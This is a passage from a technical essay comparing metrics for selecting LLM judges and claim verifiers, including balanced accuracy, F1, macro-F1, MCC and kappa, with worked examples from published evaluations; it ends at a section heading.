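According to the main text, using accuracy or F1 increases ranking error by roughly 30–50%. The table implies a much larger increase, since the loss is about twice as large with accuracy and nearly three times as large with F1.

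However, the way the simulation draws its judges favors balanced accuracy. When t and f are independent and uniform, half of all judges flag violations less often than acceptable responses. Such a judge tends to rank models backwards, and in one scenario out of eight all three judges are like this. Their balanced accuracy is below 50%, which makes them easy to identify, but their F1 can be higher than a useful judge's. On a golden set with equal classes, a backwards judge with t = 90% and f = 95% has an F1 of 63.2%, while a useful judge with t = 50% and f = 10% has an F1 of 62.5%. Part of balanced accuracy's lead must therefore come from rejecting judges that hardly anyone would consider.

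Real judges are not spread evenly over the possible values of t and f. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a summary of tests by a center at the National University of Singapore, reports that language models recognized over 96% of correct outputs but under 25% of incorrect ones. With errors as the positive class, recall is below 25% and the false positive rate is below 4%. Only 1% of the simulated judges would fall in that range. A more realistic test would draw t and f from measured judges, and balanced accuracy's advantage could well be smaller.

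Ties also weaken the measure of success. Five models make only ten pairs, so two good judges will often order the same number correctly, and the paper doesn't say how it breaks such ties. If it counts only one of the tied judges as best, a metric that picks another one fails without losing any ranking accuracy. The losses in the last column would then be more informative than the success rates.

The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes. For the same results, the main text reports 200 responses per model and a golden set of 800, while the appendix reports 2,000 for both. The paper doesn't state the golden set's prevalence for the main table either, which matters for the other metrics. F1 selects the best judge less often than accuracy does in the main table, but it does clearly better than accuracy in the appendix's test of different numbers of responses per model. Balanced accuracy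 has the smallest average loss in all the appendix's variations, including golden sets where only 0.5% to 5% of responses are violations. Its first place therefore doesn't depend on one choice of sample size or prevalence, but all the variations use the same uniform judges.

### Correcting a rate when t and f are estimates

The correction formula needs t and f, which a developer can only estimate from labelled responses. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

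[q(1 − q)/n + π²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (t − f)²,

where n is the number of new responses and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of labelled violations and non-violations. The division by J² makes weak judges very imprecise.

Suppose judge A from the first case flags 19.6% of 10,000 responses from a new model. The corrected rate is 8.3%, with a 95% margin of about 3.8 points either way. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty about f, even though the golden set has 917 non-violations. If people had instead labelled 1,000 of the new model's responses directly, the margin would have been about 1.7 points. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with human votes from Chatbot Arena, where correcting any of the seven judges they examined gave an estimate no more precise than using the same number of human labels directly. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini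 was good enough that correction gave the more precise estimate.

When the true rate is low, a small error in the estimate of f can greatly change the corrected rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, and corrected the resulting rates. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so J was high, at 0.84. If such a judge flagged 5% of new pairs, the corrected rate would be 2.2%. But if f were 5% instead of 3.2%, which is consistent with three errors in 94 pairs, the corrected rate would be zero.

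Low recall raises the opposite concern. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied agents that carry out transactions and found that a judge's recall was about 20%. In one case the judge reported no defects, and the paper concludes that a rate near zero is uninformative. That is right if the judge may be unable to detect the kinds of defect present. But if recall were 20% for every kind, no flags in 1,000 independent turns would make a defect rate above about 1.5% unlikely.

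The paper also calculates that a measured rate of 10% implies a true rate of 29% to 56%, and describes any nonzero rate from such a judge as an undercount. Both claims hold only if the judge raises few or no false flags. A judge with a false positive rate of 10% would flag 10% of the outputs from a model with no defects.

### When the judge treats two models differently

Labelling new responses directly is often more precise than correction, so correction is mainly useful because developers can estimate t and f once and reuse them for many models. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the new model's violation rate is different, as long as t and f stay the same. The shrinkage formula behind *Balanced Accuracy* relies on the same assumption, which Collot and colleagues list as a limitation, noting that a language model may favor its own outputs or those of related models.

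A small difference in a judge's error rates between two models can reverse their comparison. If the models had true violation rates of 8% and 6%, judge A would measure rates about 1.2 points apart if its error rates were the same for both. If its false positive rate were 1.4 points higher for the second model, that model would appear worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, agrees with Collot and colleagues that J is the right metric for selecting judges, but tested what happens when it differs between models. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, so the correct answers were known. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it was sound. These are the results for biology with Mistral Large as the judge, with wrong answers as the positive class:

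| | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 23.4% | 28.2% |
| Judge's recall | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Judge's false positive rate | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Measured error rate | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| Corrected with Qwen's t and f | 75.6% | 42.3% |

Gemma 3 made fewer errors, but the judge wrongly rejected a quarter of its correct answers and almost none of Qwen's. Gemma 3 therefore appeared 12.7 points worse than Qwen when it was 4.8 points better. Correcting both rates with Qwen's t and f widened the false gap to 33 points, because dividing by a J of 0.38 multiplies any difference by 2.6, real or not. The 95% interval for the corrected gap ran from 19 to 49 points, all in the wrong direction.

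Choosing the judge with the higher balanced accuracy would not have prevented this. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a higher J for both models in biology, yet it also made Gemma 3 look worse, by 11.5 points before correction and 21.8 after. On law questions, Mistral Large had the lower J, below 0.2 for both models, but came closer to the truth. It measured Gemma 3's lead as 2.5 points when the true lead was 2.6, while Gemma 4 31B put Gemma 3 behind by 4 points. Fiedler attributes Mistral Large's result to luck, because its errors on the two models were large but nearly equal.

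Fiedler recommends estimating t, f and J separately for each model and reporting the difference in J with a confidence interval. Sharing a correction between models requires that this interval include zero, but that isn't sufficient. On the mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the two models were 0.3 points apart. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the confidence intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

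PPI++ did better. It starts with the error rate in a human-labelled sample of a model's own responses, then refines that estimate using the judge's verdicts on the remaining responses. It gives a poor judge's verdicts little weight. With either judge, PPI++ estimated the mathematics gap to within about 1.2 points. In biology it ranked the models correctly but estimated the gap at about 14 points instead of 4.8. It also needs new human labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from using a judge.

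## Two verifiers with equal balanced accuracy and unequal errors

Two checkers can have the same balanced accuracy but make different errors. Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims, 45 from each of the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, to a cheap model, jev-1.13.0, and to GPT-6 Astra. Averaged over the datasets, balanced accuracy was 73.27% for jev and 73.83% for Astra. But jev passed 23.2% of the unsupported claims as supported, compared with 14.1% for Astra.

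Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe released in September 2026, returns a choice and a probability instead of text. Astra writes text, but Do Rosario and Atef told it to reply with one word and used a low reasoning setting. Its results changed little at a high setting, where its balanced accuracy was 74.11% and its false-verification rate was 13.1%.

### How the average hides the difference

The paper reports how many claims each model labeled as supported, and the other counts can be calculated from that. Jev labeled 289 claims as supported, but 46 of them were unsupported. It therefore correctly labeled 243 of the 297 supported claims and wrongly flagged the other 54. The same calculation gives 79 false flags for Astra.

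| | jev-1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims passed (of 198) | 46 (23.2%) | 28 (14.1%) |
| Supported claims flagged (of 297) | 54 (18.2%) | 79 (26.6%) |
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.27% | 73.83% |
| Balanced accuracy, all claims pooled | 79.3% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy | 79.8% | 78.4% |
| Macro-F1 | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| F1 of the unsupported class | 75.2% | 76.1% |
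| F1 of the supported class | 82.9% | 80.3% |

Astra's recall is 9.1 points higher than jev's, but its false positive rate is 8.4 points higher. Balanced accuracy depends only on the difference between the two rates, so Astra's is only 0.3 points higher on the pooled claims. A balanced accuracy of 79.5% can occur with any false-verification rate from 0% to 41%, depending on how readily the checker flags claims.

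The two verifiers also have similar F1 scores despite their different errors. Astra catches 18 more unsupported claims than jev and raises 25 more false flags, so 42% of its extra flags are correct. That is slightly more than half of jev's F1, so by the rule from Lipton and colleagues, Astra's F1 is slightly higher. With the supported class as positive, jev has the higher F1. Which verifier scores higher also depends on the sample's 40% prevalence of unsupported claims. If recall and false positive rates stayed the same, jev would have the higher F1 for the unsupported class at any prevalence below about 35%.

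The 95% confidence interval for the difference in average balanced accuracy, jev minus Astra, runs from −5.6 to 4.5 points. This interval led Do Rosario and Atef to say only that they failed to detect a difference, not that the models are equally good.

The difference in false verification is much clearer, with an interval of 4.5 to 13.6 points. The models disagreed on 26 unsupported claims, of which jev passed 22 and Astra passed 4. If both models were equally likely to pass such claims, a split this uneven would have a probability of about 0.0005. The difference on supported claims is just as clear, but there Astra made more errors. Of the 49 supported claims that only one model flagged, Astra flagged 37 and jev flagged 12. This split would also have a probability of about 0.0005 if both models were equally likely to flag such claims.

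According to do Rosario and Atef, the gap in false verification reflects a difference in permissiveness rather than skill, because any checker can lower its false verification rate by flagging more claims. On this sample, choosing Astra over jev means accepting about 1.4 extra false flags for each additional unsupported claim caught. If 10% of claims were unsupported, it would mean accepting about 8.

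The two models would also give different estimates of how often a system hallucinates. Annotators marked 40% of the claims as unsupported, while jev flagged 41.6% and Astra 50.3%. Jev's estimate is close only because its 46 misses and 54 false flags nearly cancel. Godbole and Jia found a more extreme case in summaries of interviews, where GPT-4 Turbo and a small MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12.3 points and the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2.

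### Errors on each dataset

The paper gives the class sizes and each model's balanced accuracy for every dataset, which is enough to work out how many claims in each class a model judged correctly. On AggreFact-CNN, for example, jev scored 48.7%. With 7 unsupported and 38 supported claims, it could only get that score by catching none of the 7 and passing 37 of the 38. On a few datasets, more than one combination fits, but only one is consistent with the overall totals.

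| Dataset | Unsupported claims | Caught by jev | Caught by Astra | Supported claims | Flagged by jev | Flagged by Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 7 | 0 | 3 | 38 | 1 | 2 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 27 | 14 | 25 | 18 | 3 | 12 |
| ClaimVerify | 8 | 6 | 7 | 37 | 2 | 6 |
| ExpertQA | 8 | 6 | 5 | 37 | 20 | 26 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 38 | 33 | 35 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| LFQA | 24 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 4 | 5 |
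| RAGTruth | 4 | 4 | 4 | 41 | 6 | 10 |
| REVEAL | 34 | 31 | 30 | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 6 | 2 | 3 | 39 | 4 | 3 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 7 | 5 | 5 | 38 | 4 | 5 |
| WiCE | 35 | 30 | 32 | 10 | 1 | 3 |

Both models are more permissive on some datasets than on others. Jev passed 44 of the 45 claims in AggreFact-CNN but flagged more than half of the supported claims in ExpertQA.

Much of the gap in false verification comes from AggreFact-XSum, the one-sentence news summaries. Astra caught 18 more unsupported claims than jev overall, and 11 of those were in this dataset. On the other ten datasets, jev passed 19.3% of unsupported claims and Astra passed 15.2%. Based on the paper's counts, the p-value for that smaller gap is between about 0.07 and 0.12, so the difference could be due to chance. Removing the most extreme dataset after seeing the results is a harsh test, but the evidence that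 jev is more permissive on other kinds of text is weaker than the evidence across all eleven datasets.

### Why pooling adds six points

Jev's balanced accuracy is 73.3% when averaged over datasets and 79.3% when all claims are pooled. RAGTruth has 41 supported and 4 unsupported claims in this sample, while FactCheck-GPT has 7 and 38. These are jev's results on those two datasets:

| | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
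|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 4/4 = 100% | 35/41 = 85.4% | 92.7% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 33/38 = 86.8% | 3/7 = 42.9% | 64.8% |
| Average of the two | 93.4% | 64.1% | 78.8% |
| Both pooled | 37/42 = 88.1% | 38/48 = 79.2% | 83.6% |

Jev's worst result is its specificity on FactCheck-GPT. That figure has the same weight as the RAGTruth specificity in the average, but little weight after pooling, because only 7 of the 48 supported claims come from FactCheck-GPT.

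Pooling all 11 datasets also raises jev's recall, from 68.9% to 76.8%, and its specificity, from 77.7% to 81.8%, because jev often does worse on a dataset's rarer class. Five datasets supply 158 of the 198 unsupported claims, and the other six supply 230 of the 297 supported ones.

A program that uses only the dataset a claim comes from, like the one described for the full benchmark, could exploit this. If it flagged every claim in those five datasets and passed all others, its pooled balanced accuracy would be 78.6%, almost as high as jev's, and its accuracy would be 78.4%, the same as Astra's.

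The false-verification rates of 23.2% and 14.1% are pooled too, whereas the headline balanced accuracies are averages. Do Rosario and Atef warn that the two comparisons therefore don't measure errors on the same footing. The recovered counts make it possible to average everything by dataset:

| Averaged over 11 datasets | jev-1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims passed | 31.1% | 21.3% |
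| Supported claims flagged | 22.3% | 31.1% |

Both false-verification rates are higher than in the pooled figures, but the gap between the two verifiers is about the same, at 9.8 points. The difference in their errors, despite nearly equal balanced accuracy, therefore does not come from comparing a pooled rate with an average.

### What one verdict can change

Small classes influence the average even more in this sample than in the full benchmark, because the sample has only four unsupported claims from RAGTruth. Changing the verdict on one of them changes RAGTruth recall by 25 points and balanced accuracy by 12.5. This moves the average over the 11 datasets by 1.1 points, twice the difference between jev and Astra. Changing the verdict on a supported RAGTruth claim moves the average by only 0.1 points.

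In an earlier run on the same claims, jev missed one of the four unsupported RAGTruth claims and scored 79.0% on the dataset, compared with 92.7% in the final run. Only 7 of the 495 verdicts differed between the runs, but the average across datasets rose from 72.44% to 73.27%. RAGTruth added 1.2 points to the average, and changes on the other datasets subtracted about 0.4. Some variation between runs is normal for jev. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) cites another test in which 4 of 510 labels changed when the researchers repeated identical requests.

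The variance formula for a proportion shows how much the small classes matter overall. If a checker labels a share p of a class correctly, the variance of that estimate is p(1 − p)/m, where m is the number of claims in the class. Averaged balanced accuracy is the mean of 22 such estimates, two for each dataset, so its standard error is

**√(sum of p(1 − p)/m over the 22 classes) / 22.**

With p = 80% everywhere, the standard error is 2.4 points, which matches the width of the paper's intervals for the individual models. The six smallest unsupported classes contain 40 of the 495 claims but contribute 56% of the variance. If each dataset's claims were split evenly between the two classes, the standard error would be 1.8 points. The uneven split therefore reduces precision as much as discarding about 43% of an evenly split sample would.

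The usual methods can also understate this uncertainty. The intervals in Do Rosario and Atef come from a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing claims. Both models caught all four of RAGTruth's unsupported claims, so every resample of those claims also gives 100% recall, and the interval shows no uncertainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that both bootstrap and standard intervals are too narrow for small test sets. Even with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

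For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, whose width doesn't shrink to zero when every answer is right. The 95% Wilson interval is 51% to 100% for four correct verdicts out of four, and 0% to 35% for jev's zero out of seven on AggreFact-CNN.

### The same pattern in a larger sample

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* contains a similar tie that small classes can't explain. It tested checkers on 2,675 whole responses from RAGTruth, 943 of them with unsupported content. Three checkers had a balanced accuracy of about 82.6%: jev, pplx (Perplexity's decision model), and gpt-6-sol (a general-purpose model). The precision and F1 below are calculated from the published error rates.

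| Checker | Unsupported responses passed | Supported responses flagged | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | about 92% | about 79% | 84.6% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% | about 75% | about 77% | 82.1% |
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% | about 64% | about 76% | 78.9% |

Pplx passes more than five times as many unsupported responses as gpt-6-sol, and gpt-6-sol flags nine times as many supported ones as pplx. F1 differs by less than three points. Macro-F1 separates the three checkers somewhat better but ranks pplx first, so choosing by macro-F1 would favor the checker that misses the most unsupported responses.

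Jev's tendency to pass or flag also depends on the task. In the same paper, it missed 81% of the contradictions in one set of reasoning chains, but when it checked whether responses followed instructions, it wrongly flagged 56% of the responses that did follow them.

Godbole and Jia reported a similar case on LLM-AggreFact in 2025. On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo passed 68% of the supported claims and flagged 53% of the unsupported ones. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy, but its two rates were nearly reversed.

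### Limits of the comparison

Do Rosario and Atef used only the benchmark's development split and chose their prompts and metrics while they could see its results. They published the list of 495 claims, but there is no code to reproduce how they drew it. The list came from an exploratory run of jev and includes only claims that jev answered. The sample therefore can't show how often jev fails to answer, and a fresh sample might give somewhat different error rates.

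Both authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which Do Rosario founded and which sells a product that includes claim verification. They say the company pays full price for both models and that neither vendor saw the paper before publication. They released every prediction, so others can check the counts.

The test setup is another source of doubt. Do Rosario and Atef tried to include MiniCheck as a third checker, but their version scored 61.6% on the test split, far below the published 75.0%. They excluded it and don't claim that the rest of their setup is sound. The fault is probably in code that the other two models didn't use, such as the code that splits long documents.

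Human labeling errors could matter as much as model errors, because one wrong label in RAGTruth's unsupported class would also move that dataset's balanced accuracy by many points. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) ranked ten checkers by macro-F1 before and after correcting wrong labels and removing ambiguous claims. Four checkers with similar scores changed rank.

The ranking of jev and Astra is just as easily reversed. Do Rosario and Atef noticed that jev's instructions listed wrong names as a reason to reject a claim, while Astra's did not. They added this reason to Astra's prompt and ran Astra again. Nine verdicts changed, all on supported claims, and Astra's average rose from 73.06% to 73.83%, passing jev's 73.27%. Astra's false-verification rate stayed at 14.1%.

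## Which sets of numbers expose which failure

Do Rosario and Atef reported false-verification rates alongside balanced accuracy. Without those rates, jev and Astra would have looked interchangeable. Exposing other failures takes different numbers. The cases so far fall into six types. The table gives each type a fixed recall and false positive rate, and names a published case that resembles it.

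| Failure | Recall | False positive rate | Similar published case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flags | 100% | 100% | Seven models on Panda's financial statements |
| Never flags | 0% | 0% | True-NLI on FaithBench, which flagged about 3% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | Llama 2 70B on ReaLMistake's fact verification, at a higher flag rate |
| Flags too freely | 95% | 60% | Qwen 3 235B on Panda's financial statements |
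| Flags too seldom | 40% | 5% | GPT-4.1 Mini on VeriTrail's news claims |
| Discriminates well, but drowns in false alarms when unsupported items are rare | 90% | 10% | GauntletScore on RAGTruth |

### Six failures at three prevalences

The next table applies the earlier formulas to these six checkers. A number is in bold if a reader who knows the prevalence can see the failure from it without doing any arithmetic.

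| Prevalence | Checker | F1 | Macro-F1 | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Always flags | 9.5% | **4.8%** | **50%** | **5.0%** | **100%** |
| 5% | Never flags | **0%** | 48.7% | **50%** | **undefined** | **0%** |
| 5% | Guesses at random | 9.1% | 37.3% | **50%** | **5.0%** | 50% |
| 5% | Flags too freely | 14.2% | 35.6% | 67.5% | **7.7%** | **61.8%** |
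| 5% | Flags too seldom | 34.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% | 29.6% | 6.8% |
| 5% | Discriminates well | 47.4% | 70.9% | 90% | **32.1%** | **14.0%** |
| 50% | Always flags | 66.7% | 33.3% | **50%** | **50.0%** | **100%** |
| 50% | Never flags | **0%** | 33.3% | **50%** | **undefined** | **0%** |
| 50% | Guesses at random | 50.0% | 50.0% | **50%** | **50.0%** | 50% |
| 50% | Flags too freely | 74.5% | 64.8% | 67.5% | 61.3% | **77.5%** |
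| 50% | Flags too seldom | 55.2% | 64.8% | 67.5% | 88.9% | **22.5%** |
| 50% | Discriminates well | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90% | 90.0% | 50% |
| 90% | Always flags | 94.7% | 47.4% | **50%** | **90.0%** | **100%** |
| 90% | Never flags | **0%** | **9.1%** | **50%** | **undefined** | **0%** |
| 90% | Guesses at random | 64.3% | 40.5% | **50%** | **90.0%** | 50% |
| 90% | Flags too freely | 94.2% | 68.7% | 67.5% | 93.4% | 91.5% |
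| 90% | Flags too seldom | 56.9% | 41.4% | 67.5% | 98.6% | **36.5%** |
| 90% | Discriminates well | 94.2% | 79.2% | 90% | 98.8% | 82.0% |

No single column exposes the faults of all six checkers. Balanced accuracy identifies the three checkers without skill but doesn't distinguish between them. It is 67.5% for two checkers with opposite faults, and 90% for one whose flags are mostly wrong at a prevalence of 5%. Precision equals the prevalence whenever a checker flags without skill, but it doesn't measure misses. Macro-F1 exposes a constant answer only when that answer is the rarer label.

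F1 is least helpful at a prevalence of 90%. Always flagging, flagging too freely and discriminating well all score between 94.2% and 94.7% there.

Two failing checkers have no bold numbers. At a prevalence of 90%, the checker that flags too freely wrongly flags 60% of supported items. Because so few items are supported, its flag rate is still 91.5%, close to the prevalence, and 93% of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 5%, the checker that flags too seldom misses 60% of unsupported items, but it wrongly flags enough supported items that its flag rate roughly matches the prevalence.

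*Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers about medical images, reports a number with the same weakness. The number is false acceptances minus false rejections, divided by the number of items, so a positive value means the verifier accepts too much. With unsupported items as the positive class, this equals the prevalence minus the flag rate. For the checker that flags too rarely, it is −1.75 points at a prevalence of 5%, which would suggest a slight tendency to flag too much.

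At a prevalence of 90%, the checker that discriminates well is almost always right when it flags an item. But it passes 18% of items, and half of those are unsupported, which is a problem for a user who publishes whatever it passes. None of the five columns shows this.

### Testing small sets of numbers

**Balanced accuracy with precision** reveals false alarms that balanced accuracy alone misses. If the prevalence is also known, a reader can usually calculate everything else. Precision p gives the ratio of the false positive rate to recall, k = π/(1 − π) × (1 − p)/p, and recall is then J/(1 − k). For the checker that flags too seldom at a prevalence of 5%, k is 0.125 and J is 0.35, so recall is 0.35/0.875, or 40%. The calculation fails at a balanced accuracy of 50%, where it becomes 0/0. Always flagging and tossing a coin have the same balanced accuracy and precision, so this pair can't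 distinguish them. Near 50%, rounding in the published figures can also change the result a lot.

**Recall and specificity with prevalence** expose all six failures. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, points out that these three numbers determine every other ratio of the four counts. But readers have to calculate precision themselves. Recall and specificity of 90% look excellent, and few people will see at a glance that only 32% of the flags are correct at a prevalence of 5%.

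Of jev and Astra, one judge has higher recall and the other has higher specificity, so the right choice between them depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Choosing by a single score would skip that question. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot and colleagues considered reporting recall and specificity as a pair but decided against it, because the comparison is ambiguous when each judge wins on one measure. They are right about the ambiguity, and a developer who must pick a judge automatically does need a single score.

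**F1 with its always-flag floor** works tolerably when unsupported items are rare. At a prevalence of 5%, the floor is 9.5%, and the three checkers without skill score at or below it. The other three score above it, but a reader can't tell from F1 whether their remaining errors are misses or false flags. At a prevalence of 90%, the floor is 94.7%, and all five checkers besides the one that always flags score below it, including the one with a balanced accuracy of 90%. A reader who used the floor as a pass mark would reject that good checker along with the bad ones.

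F1 is more useful when reported with the false positive rate. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), which looks for faulty tasks in coding benchmarks, reports both and states that faulty tasks are the positive class. It discards every task it flags, so the false positive rate is the share of good tasks lost. If the prevalence π is known, recall can be calculated from F1 and the false positive rate f as F1 × (π + (1 − π)f) / (π(2 − F1)).

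### The Matthews correlation coefficient and Cohen's kappa

Some researchers would replace these sets with one number that uses all four counts. Their usual candidate is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

**MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))**

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between labels and verdicts when both are coded as 0 and 1. It is 1 if every verdict is right, −1 if every verdict is wrong, and about zero for random flagging. If a predictor flags everything or nothing, one of the four sums under the square root is zero, so MCC is 0/0 and undefined. Programs need a convention for this case, and zero is the natural one because random flagging has an expected MCC of zero at any flag rate between 0 and 1.

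Cohen's kappa compares a checker's accuracy with the accuracy a, which random flagging at the same rate q would get:

**kappa = (accuracy − a) / (1 − a), where a = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)**

Both can be written in terms of Youden's J, and Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, derive the relation for MCC:

**MCC = J × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))**

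The table shows what this does to the three checkers that have some skill.

| Checker | J | MCC at 5% | MCC at 50% | MCC at 90% | Kappa at 5% | Kappa at 50% | Kappa at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags too freely | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Flags too seldom | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Discriminates well | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

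MCC and kappa reflect the false alarms at a prevalence of 5%, where the best checker's MCC falls from 0.80 to 0.50 and its kappa from 0.80 to 0.43. They also separate the two checkers with equal J, but which checker scores higher depends on the prevalence.

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, notes that an extra error can sometimes raise both metrics. With two labels, this can happen only when kappa is below zero, so it hardly matters for checkers.

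Collot and colleagues reject kappa because it was designed to measure whether two annotators agree, whereas a judge is compared with the truth. They add that a correction for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known. This second argument is overstated. If 5% of outputs are unsupported, a checker that never flags anything is 95% accurate, even when every label is known to be correct. J gives that checker a score of zero, which is the reason to prefer it to accuracy. The table better supports their other objection, that kappa falls sharply when one class is rare.

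### MCC or informedness?

Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, argued that MCC is more reliable than F1 and accuracy because it is high only if a classifier does well on all four counts in the confusion matrix. A year later, with Tötsch, they extended the argument to balanced accuracy and informedness (another name for J). MCC² equals J times markedness, which is precision plus the share of passes that are correct, minus 1. Neither factor can exceed 1, so if MCC is 0.9, both are at least 0.9², or 0.81. Recall, specificity, precision and the share of correct passes are then all at least 81%. A high J guarantees only that recall, specificity and one of the other two are high.

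One of their invented examples shows the widest gap between J and MCC. A classifier finds 100 of 101 positives among 100,001 cases but also flags 5,000 negatives. J is 0.94, but MCC is 0.136 because only 2% of the flags are correct. Chicco and colleagues don't call this classifier useless, since a flag makes a case 19 times as likely to be positive and a pass makes it almost certain to be negative. They see the two metrics as suited to different questions.

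Powers defends informedness with a betting argument. Suppose a checker bets one coin on each verdict, and a fair bookmaker pays out according to how rare each label is. At a prevalence of 5%, a correct flag returns 20 coins and a correct pass returns about 1.05. Always passing wins 95% of the bets but only breaks even. Always flagging and random guessing also break even on average. The average profit per bet is J, so J measures how much better the checker does than guessing, whatever the mix of labels.

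Chicco and colleagues accept this point. They imagine students who copy some answers in a yes/no exam and guess the others, and find that J always equals the share of answers copied. By the formula above, if 5% of the correct answers are "yes" and a student copies half and tosses a coin for the rest, J is 0.50 but MCC is only 0.24. They also recommend J for comparing classifiers tested on different datasets. In their example, a classifier with an MCC of 0.3 on data with 5% positives is better than one with an MCC of 0.4 on balanced data.

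*Never mind the metrics -- what about the uncertainty?* (2022) takes neither side. It describes Zhu's 2020 challenge to the claim that MCC is a balanced measure even when classes differ greatly in size, and finds that the claim's wording seems to come from Wikipedia editors, not from MCC's published advocates. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) generally favors MCC, but it also lists the measure's dependence on prevalence as an obstacle to comparing datasets.

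*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) raises a more basic objection to MCC. For a given test set, MCC is J multiplied by a factor that grows as the flag rate moves away from 50% in either direction. If two systems have the same J, the one whose flag rate is further from 50% therefore gets the higher MCC. The paper treats this reward as arbitrary and favors calculating the expected cost of the errors instead.

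The three checkers that tied on RAGTruth's responses, with balanced accuracies of about 82.6%, show the effect. Pplx flagged about 26% of responses, jev 37% and gpt-6-sol 52%, and their MCCs work out at 0.71, 0.64 and 0.62. MCC therefore ranks pplx first, even though it passed 31.5% of the unsupported responses and gpt-6-sol passed only 5.9%, which makes pplx the wrong choice for a team that mainly wants to avoid misses. The factor is still meaningful for some purposes, because MCC ranks judges by how well they separate similar models.

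For checkers, the advice from both sides agrees in most situations. LLM-AggreFact's datasets range from 7.8% to 76.6% unsupported, so J or balanced accuracy suits a comparison across them. MCC is a reasonable summary for one test set whose prevalence matches real use, provided that its weighting of misses and false flags roughly matches how much each matters in that use. *SoftMCC* (Canay, 2026) adapts MCC to use probabilities instead of yes/no verdicts, which avoids choosing a threshold. In 18 imbalanced settings, this version ranked models more consistently across repeated splits of the data, but the models it selected were no better.

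### Two formulas called macro-F1

The name "macro-F1" is used for two formulas, the average of the classes' F1 scores and the harmonic mean of class-averaged precision and class-averaged recall. Opitz cites a proof that the two can differ by up to 0.5.

INFUSE, which flagged 516 of VeriTrail's 517 news claims, comes surprisingly close to that limit:

| Checker, VeriTrail news claims | Average of the two F1 scores | Harmonic mean of average precision and average recall |
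|---|---|---|
| Always flag | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| INFUSE | 20.0% | 55.6% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9% | 65.7% |

INFUSE passed only one claim, which was supported, so its precision on the supported class is 100%. This raises its average precision to 62%, which also raises the harmonic mean. For always flagging, the table counts the undefined precision on the supported class as zero. Compared with always flagging, INFUSE's one correct pass adds 36 points under the second formula and 0.3 under the first. The gap between INFUSE and GPT-4.1 Mini is 43 points under the first formula and 10 under the second.

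Papers often don't say which version they used. Opitz examined 42 overview papers from recent SemEval competitions, an annual series of language-processing contests, and found that only 10 gave a formula for their metric. In 31 of the papers, the organizers gave no argument for their choice or appealed to custom. Six more gave what Opitz considered a weak argument, for example that the classes were imbalanced, without explaining how the metric would help. Opitz found the argument sensible in the other five. One team in a 2023 contest reported that it had trained and tuned its system without realizing that the organizers used the other version of macro-F1.

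The choice of metric can change which system wins. In a 2017 contest on the sentiment of tweets, the organizers ranked 37 systems by recall averaged over three classes, and two systems shared first place. The fifth-place system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, and its recalls, between 64.0% and 69.8%, were more even than either winner's. One winner's recalls ranged from 51.4% to 87.8%. By Opitz's count, the winners' papers had 555 and 271 citations, and none of the next six had more than 30. The winners may not have been better systems, despite those citations, and Opitz suggests that organizers without a strong case for one metric should name several winners.

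### ProcessBench's F1

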